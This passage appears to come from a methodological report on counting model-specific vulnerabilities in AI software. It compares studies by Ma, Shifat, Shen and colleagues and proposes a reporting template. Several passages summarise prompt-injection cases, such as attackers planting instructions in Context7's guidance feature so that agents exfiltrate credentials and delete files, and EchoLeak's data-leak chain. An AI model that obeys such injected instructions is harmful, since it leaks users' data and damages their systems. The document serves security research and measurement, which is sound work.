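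No case is conventional by entry but model-specific by impact, and none is a wrong-judgement case. Adding Thacker's log-reading assistant as a thirteenth case would raise both the impact share and the exclusive share to between 8% and 15%. CVE-based sets tend to leave out such cases, so a low impact share in a set like this one is partly due to where the cases came from.

Sorting the cases by the weakness label on their records would produce another count. Seven of the twelve have labels that are easy to compare, and only one of those, GitLab's CWE-1427, is model-specific. Some labels have changed. EchoLeak's was CWE-77, command injection, in a copy that Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, last modified in August 2025, and GCVE now shows the broader CWE-74. LlamaIndex's label was first for creating temporary files in an insecure folder and later became SQL injection. Both changes replaced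 one conventional label with another, so they would affect a breakdown by weakness but not the model-specific share.

The denominator can change without any new discovery. Counting both Vanna records would count one function twice. Under the exemption that LlamaIndex described to HiddenLayer (2024), a study that collects CVEs would miss a similar flaw found after the JSONalyze engine moved to the experimental package. If vendors move their riskiest model features into exempt packages, the measured share could fall even though the features are still in use.

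### Matching the rule to the purpose

A manager dividing up engineering time should count by fix location, because that count shows where the work is. The detailed field is more useful than a yes or no, because the places where developers made or could make repairs in this set include a chat display, a query engine, a tool's shell command and a model-file loader, and each may belong to a different team. Counting components is also better than counting cases, because one change, such as limiting links to approved sites, can block many attacks. The strict share doesn't show that resistant models have no value, because patches mostly reflect what developers control.

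The entry point matters most for threat modelling, because a team needs to know every place where an outsider's text can reach the model, whatever flaw comes later. VulnCheck filed a record of one unexpected place under MITRE's entry for prompt injection. Context7 supplies documentation to coding agents, and attackers could put instructions into its feature for custom guidance. Another user's agent could receive those instructions when it requested documentation, then send credentials to the attacker and delete files. A team would not learn from the impact or a later fix that it should treat a documentation service as a source of hostile text.

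A yes-or-no entry rule is too coarse because it doesn't record who the attacker is. EchoLeak and GitLab start with a stranger's email or comment, but in other cases the attacker may be the person typing the question. A product that only employees can query is exposed to strangers if it reads outside material, and to the second kind of attack only if an employee is hostile. Teams should report the two kinds separately, including for the port tool, which a stranger may be able to reach only through outside material.

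Impact is the right basis for estimating loss. An insurer or a finance department can price a data leak or a server takeover without knowing which component failed. Of the seven cases that certainly need the model, two disclose private data, at least three let the attacker run code, and one creates files and can stop a service. An impact share near zero means that these losses are of familiar kinds, not that the model contributed little to them. To estimate how much loss better models could prevent, the analyst should add up the losses from the cases in M by type.

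Loss estimates also need weights, because cases differ in severity. Ma and colleagues rated 51.2% of their 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities as critical, a much higher share than among the other AI software flaws they compared. If expected losses followed the severity scores, model-dependent cases would make up a larger share of the loss than of the count. But severity scores don't measure loss, and EchoLeak was rated critical even though nobody is known to have exploited it.

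The inclusive and exclusive shares suit research and policy decisions, which depend on what a whole class of improvement would achieve. Someone considering funding for models that separate instructions from data would look at the inclusive share, because it includes the mixed chains that such models could stop. Someone asking whether existing rules for secure software would be enough would look at the exclusive share, because it covers the cases that would remain. The fractional share is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a budget shared by two teams, but it doesn't predict the result of either team's work.

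These choices leave room for selective reporting. A company that sells injection detectors benefits from a count by entry point, and a model developer that wants application vendors to take responsibility benefits from the strict fix rule. Both could publish accurate but different percentages from the same records. A study is more convincing if it states its purpose and counting rule before classifying the cases, and also reports the shares under the other counting rules.

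### A reporting template

Anyone who publishes a share of cases should include enough information for readers to calculate the share under the other ways of counting. The right-hand column gives an example using the twelve cases.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and rule | How many attacks would fail if models ignored injected text? Inclusive count |
| Source of the cases | Public vulnerabilities, chosen by hand, so the level can't be generalised |
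| Unit and denominator | 12 vulnerabilities, one per row |
| Inclusive share, lower and upper bound | 7 to 8 of 12 (58% to 67%) |
| Exclusive share, lower and upper bound | 0 to 1 of 12 (0% to 8%) |
| Shares under the other rules | Entry point 58% to 75%; strict fix 0% to 25%; broad fix 8% to 75%; impact 0% to 8% |
| Doubtful cases, with the reason | mcp-markdownify-server: a direct call may work. GitLab: unrestricted links may or may not be a flaw |
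| Cases that might not belong in the set | Port tool: the server may reject the argument |
| Evidence for the repairs | ChuanhuChatGPT's from a published account of the patch; the other eight model-route cases doubtful under the broad rule |

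## Why published shares of model-specific vulnerabilities differ

Two studies published in 2026 report different shares of AI software vulnerabilities that come from language models. Ma and colleagues found that 41 of 2,888 vulnerabilities, or 1.4%, needed a model, while Shifat and colleagues labelled 18 of 100 security advisories as prompt injection. Both teams used public records of flaws in open-source software, but most of the gap comes from which records they collected and what they counted, so neither is necessarily wrong.

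### How 2,888 records became 41

Ma and colleagues began with the 230 open-source components on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. Huntr's list covers eleven categories, including agents and inference servers as well as machine-learning frameworks, web servers and general Python and C/C++ projects. The team searched for the components' names in the affected-product fields of three databases. A flaw was therefore included because it was in a listed component, whether or not it involved a language model.

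Five researchers judged 116 flaws to be related to language models and divided them into two types. Attackers can exploit 41 of them, the "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, only through a model's actions. The other 75, the "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities, occur in the software around a model but don't depend on it.

The 41 cases are 1.4% of the 2,888 records and 35% of the 116. The first figure is more useful to someone who maintains a whole stack of AI software and wants to know which flaws to expect, and the second to someone designing security tests for products built on language models. The choice of denominator alone makes a 25-fold difference, putting the first share below Shifat's 18% and the second above it.

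An earlier version of the same paper started from the same 2,888 records and kept 205, or 7.1%. It used a wider definition, under which a vulnerability counted if the model had at least one of three roles:

- source, where the attack starts through the model's own interface, such as a user's prompt
- actuator, where the model passes on or transforms the attacker's input on its way to a vulnerable component
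- target, where the attack ends by damaging the model's behaviour or safeguards

The third role, target, doesn't require the model to do anything for the attacker. A tampered model file could qualify because it compromises the model, even if the model never generates any text. Target was the most common role among the 205. Nineteen of them were labeled as unsafe loading of untrusted data, and 17 as path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. The stricter definition probably removed many cases of this kind, since the later version treats the Transformers file-loading flaw as one that needs no model. The change in definition shifted the share about fivefold, even though the records were the same and the question was largely the same.

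In the earlier version, Ma and colleagues concluded that models are more often targets or intermediaries than the "root cause". By root cause they meant roughly the place where the attack starts, so their finding concerns entry points and doesn't establish which component was at fault under the removal or broken-rule tests. They also took the 93% of records that didn't qualify as evidence of "a prevalent misclassification" in vulnerability databases. That criticism seems unfair, because the databases had filed most of these flaws under ordinary weaknesses. The researchers had selected them as candidates by searching for AI components.

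The count of 41 could be too low. In the earlier version, each reviewer covered about 100 records a day, spending roughly five minutes on each to read the description, any demonstration of the attack and the developers' patch. That is long enough to recognise a flaw in a file loader but probably too short to reconstruct a poorly documented chain. If reviewers missed the model's role in 1% of the 2,847 records outside the group, the count would rise by 28 and the share would rise from 1.4% to 2.4%.

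The count may also be low because Ma and colleagues were building a benchmark for repair tools, which needs reproducible flaws. In the earlier version, they set aside 104 of the 205 vulnerabilities before testing repairs, because the records didn't identify a version, lacked detail or didn't lead to a stable reproduction. If the later 41 passed through a similar filter, 1.4% is a minimum. Their treatment of tool servers may have raised the count, because an attacker may be able to use a direct call to exploit some of the flaws they included.

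### The 11 cases in LLMSCBench

Ma and colleagues also applied their stricter test to an older dataset, LLMSCBench, and report that only 11 of its 1,229 vulnerability records (0.9%) need the model. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the dataset. Four of the seven researchers worked on both papers.

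One study collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. It used each application's list of requirements to trace its direct and indirect dependencies, 8,862 libraries in total, and looked them up in vulnerability databases. This procedure does not examine what a language model does. Pillow, an image-processing library, had 36 critical vulnerabilities, more than any other library.

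Pillow, an image library, belongs in the dataset because the researchers wanted to know how much vulnerable code AI applications inherit. They found that 49% of the applications depend on at least one library with a known vulnerability, and that figure would have been wrong without Pillow. The 0.9% share therefore doesn't measure the dataset's quality, and it would mislead only someone who took all 1,229 records to be language-model vulnerabilities.

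The figure of 11 looks low given that LangChain, a library for connecting models to tools and data, has 24 critical vulnerabilities in LLMSCBench. One LangChain flaw, CVE-2024-8309, lets an attacker use injected text to make the model write malicious queries to a graph database. If many of the 24 were like it, 11 would be an undercount. But Ma, Quan and colleagues list libraries by version, so their total may count the same flaw more than once. It would be worth checking the LangChain records before relying on the 0.9%.

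The same paper also has a much smaller collection. The researchers searched user discussions and GitHub issues for 13 kinds of risk and found 459 candidate reports about applications. Three of them checked each report and kept 50. Four of the 50, or 8%, concerned prompt injection, so one more would raise the share by almost two percentage points. About three-quarters concerned ordinary security or privacy problems, such as a new user seeing other people's chat histories. The categories also include unsafe handling of model output and manipulating a model into unauthorised actions, so the researchers could have filed a mixed chain under any of three categories.

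Readers could thus take either figure from LLMSCBench, 0.9% for published flaws in libraries or 8% for complaints from application users. Users can report that a chatbot ignored its instructions without knowing which library, if any, was at fault.

### Patches at the model's boundary

Ma and colleagues also examined the developers' patches. The median patch for a model-dependent vulnerability changed 43 lines, compared with 14 in the comparison group, and all the changed code was at the boundary where the program handles the model's output. None of the 41 cases is model-specific under the strict fix rule, which counts only changes to the model or its prompt, but all 41 are under the broad rule. The model-specific share of the 2,888 records is therefore 0% or 1.4%, depending on the rule.

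The zero owes a lot to the team's replay tests, which kept out any repair that changed only the model or its prompt.

This finding helps classify three of the twelve hand-picked cases, Langroid, vLLM and mcp-markdownify-server, which were doubtful under the broad rule. If every patch lay at the boundary, all three count as model-specific, and the lower end of that range rises from 8% to 33%. But mcp-markdownify-server counts only if an analyst accepts that a tool reading its arguments is handling model output, as Ma and colleagues evidently do.

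Fix rules also exclude cases that nobody has repaired. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time, and 77 of the 1,229 LLMSCBench vulnerabilities (6%) had no fixed version. An analyst can guess where a repair would go, but should count those cases separately from patched ones.

This group probably takes more engineering work than its number of cases suggests. Its patches are about three times as long, and automated tools do badly on the prompt-injection cases. In the earlier version of the paper, the most successful tool repaired 54 of 101 vulnerabilities, but only 8 of the 28 that involved prompt injection (29%), compared with 46 of the other 73 (63%). One tool's repair of the Vanna flaw stopped the attack by restricting the generated code so tightly that the library could no longer draw its charts.

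### Weighting by severity

Of the 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2%) are critical under the standard scoring system. The paper is inconsistent about the gaps between this share and those of the comparison groups, giving 15.5 and 30.3 percentage points in its abstract but 28.8 and 35.1 in its body. Severity counts from the other datasets can be used as a separate check.

| Set | Critical | Share of the set |
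|---|---|---|
| 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities, Ma and colleagues, later version | 21 | 51% |
| 205 vulnerabilities, Ma and colleagues, earlier version | 48 | 23% |
| 295 advisories, Shifat and colleagues | 59 | 20% |
| 1,229 library vulnerabilities, Ma, Quan and colleagues | 207 | 17% |

The last two sets contain mostly conventional flaws, and about a fifth of each is critical. The model-dependent group has a much higher share of critical flaws, but only under the narrow definition. If all 41 cases were among the earlier 205 and kept their scores, 27 of the 164 that dropped out (16%) are critical, which is close to the share for AI software in general.

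Counting only critical vulnerabilities would raise the share of model-dependent cases. If 17% of the 2,888 records were critical, as in LLMSCBench, there would be about 490 critical flaws. The 21 that need a model would make up 4.3% of them, roughly three times the 1.4% share of model-dependent cases overall. This is a rough estimate because it applies the proportion of critical flaws in one dataset to another.

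Part of the difference in severity follows from the definition, because a flaw counts among the 41 only if a model's output reaches an operation that can do damage, and in many such cases that operation runs code. Injections that only produce a bad answer rarely get a record. Scorers also have to decide whether someone who must go through a model counts as an attacker with no privileges, as in the port tool's advisory. EchoLeak's two published scores, 9.3 and 7.5, fall on either side of the 9.0 threshold for a critical rating, so a single scoring choice can move a case into or out of the critical group.

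### Eighteen injections and no new weakness

Shifat and colleagues instead searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. Since a keyword match doesn't show that the software has much to do with language models, they also reviewed the 133 affected packages. They counted a package as associated with language models if it would lose its core purpose without them.

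| Type of package | Packages | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with language models, such as vLLM | 84 | 226 |
| Possibly associated, such as the Milvus database | 16 | 34 |
| Not associated | 33 | 35 |

This is a removal test applied to the product instead of the vulnerability. vLLM has no purpose without a language model, but an attacker may not need a model to exploit a flaw in how vLLM loads data. The 226 advisories in the first row therefore cover flaws in language-model software, and fewer than 226 depend on a model.

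The researchers drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 advisories in the first two rows. Two of the researchers coded the sample independently, with the high agreement reported earlier. Given sampling error alone, the true share of injections among the 260 could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

They also tabulated the CWE labels already on the 295 advisories. The most common was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of untrusted data with 22 each. They found no evidence of a new class of coding error specific to language models. This is a fair conclusion about code, but the table can't be used to count prompt injections. CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, was available throughout the period but is not among the ten most common. The tenth occurs 11 times, so CWE-1427 appears on at most 11 advisories, or 4%. Some of the 22 advisories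 labeled command injection may also involve prompt injection, because MITRE's notes on another entry had suggested that label for it.

The OWASP labels lead to a different result because they describe how an attack travels through a system. At most 5 of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection would keep that label if each mixed case were attributed to the later flaw.

There may be fewer than five pure injections, because 5 of the 18 advisories were also labelled sensitive information disclosure and 6 were labelled supply chain, which covers compromised or vulnerable components. The number could be anywhere from zero, if those labels cover all five remaining advisories, to five, if they fall entirely on the other 13. The paper's overlap counts aren't enough to determine the number, but the annotated dataset that Shifat and colleagues describe as part of their replication package would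 be. An analyst would probably want to ignore the disclosure label here anyway, since disclosure is a harm and not a flaw.

The overlaps also allow a wider count. An analyst interested in every advisory where a model's input, output or authority played a part could combine prompt injection (18), output handling (12) and excessive agency (20). Adding them counts some advisories twice, so the analyst subtracts the three pairwise overlaps and adds back the 7 with all three labels:

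18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29

The same 100 advisories therefore give a share of at most 5%, 18% or 29%. None of these is an inclusive share as defined for the twelve cases, because the coders didn't ask whether the attack would work without a model. For example, they labelled the port tool as prompt injection even though anyone who can connect to its server can exploit it directly. The 18% is closest to a count by entry point.

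The two research teams also classify flaws in ordinary libraries differently. Ma and colleagues exclude them from the model-dependent group, while Shifat and colleagues often give them the supply-chain label, the most common one, which applies to 44 of the 100 advisories. OWASP's list includes a category for such flaws, so a reader may see most of the advisories described as "LLM risks" even though only 18 have the prompt injection label.

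### Flows from model output to tools

A third rule, from *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025), is based on how data moves through the program. The paper examines vulnerabilities in agent applications, in which a model carries out tasks by calling tools. According to Ma and colleagues, it covers 221 vulnerabilities, and the rule concerns data flows from the model's output to those tools.

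This rule is useful for finding dangerous code because a developer can trace such a flow without deciding who was at fault. It would include both LlamaIndex, where a database runs the model's query, and the port tool, where the model supplies an argument, so it doesn't separate flaws that need a model from flaws that an attacker can also reach directly. EchoLeak fits the rule less well because the model's output went to a web page without a tool call.

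Dividing 221 by 2,888 also wouldn't give a meaningful share. If a study collects only cases with a flow from model output, nearly all its cases will involve a model because of how they were selected. Ma and colleagues list two other datasets, of 529 and 180 vulnerabilities in the language-model supply chain, and say that these and Shen's set were built without strictly verifying whether the model takes part in the attack. The sizes of such collections reflect how widely each team searched more than how common model-dependent flaws are.

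### The shares side by side

| Study | Unit | Denominator | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, later version | Vulnerability, after removing duplicates | 2,888 in 230 AI components | Exploitation involves a model | 1.4% (41) |
| The same | The same | 116 related to language models | The same | 35% (41) |
| Ma and colleagues, earlier version | The same | 2,888 | Model is source, actuator or target | 7.1% (205) |
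| Recount of LLMSCBench by Ma and colleagues | Vulnerability in a library | 1,229 | Exploitation involves a model | 0.9% (11) |
| Ma, Quan and colleagues | Problem reported by users | 50 about applications | Researchers classed it as prompt injection | 8% (4) |
| Shifat and colleagues | Advisory | 100, sampled from 260 | Prompt injection is one of its OWASP labels | 18% |
| The same | The same | 100 | Mixed cases go to the later flaw | 5% or less |
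| The same | The same | 100 | Injection, output handling or excessive agency | 29% |
| The same | The same | 295 | CWE label for prompt injection | 4% or less |
| Shen and colleagues | Vulnerability in an agent application | 221 | Model output flows to a tool | None, as the rule selects the cases |

The most comparable figures in the table are probably the 35% from Ma and colleagues and the 29% from the combined OWASP labels. Both apply to software already judged to be related to language models, and both include mixed chains. Their similarity could still be a coincidence, since only one team required the model to take part in the exploit.

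### What never reaches these datasets

All the sets consist of open-source software or applications shared on a public site. EchoLeak, the best-documented mixed chain discussed here, appears in none of them because Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted service and no package database lists it. For the same reason, the sets omit assistants inside commercial email, banking or customer-service products, which are the most likely to handle strangers' text alongside private data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Huntr may leave out relevant components. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude vendors' own advisories and CVE entries published elsewhere.

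Vendors of hosted services also repair conventional flaws without publishing anything, so counting every unpublished flaw could raise or lower the model-specific share. Prompt injections are still likely to be missing more often, because many have no version number or patch and vendors decline to record some of them.

None of the 100 advisories was given the OWASP label for system prompt leakage or misinformation, although both are on OWASP's list of ten risks. Shifat and colleagues think this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of these problems.

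A small number of missing cases could change the lowest shares substantially. If the records left out 275 model-dependent vulnerabilities and no conventional ones, the share that Ma and colleagues found would rise from 1.4% to 10%. If half the cases in a set of the same size were already model-dependent, it would take about 600 missing model-dependent cases to raise the share by the same 8.6 percentage points. When the measured share is close to zero, researchers learn more by searching for unrecorded injections, for example in bug bounty reports that vendors closed, than by adding more library flaws to the data set.
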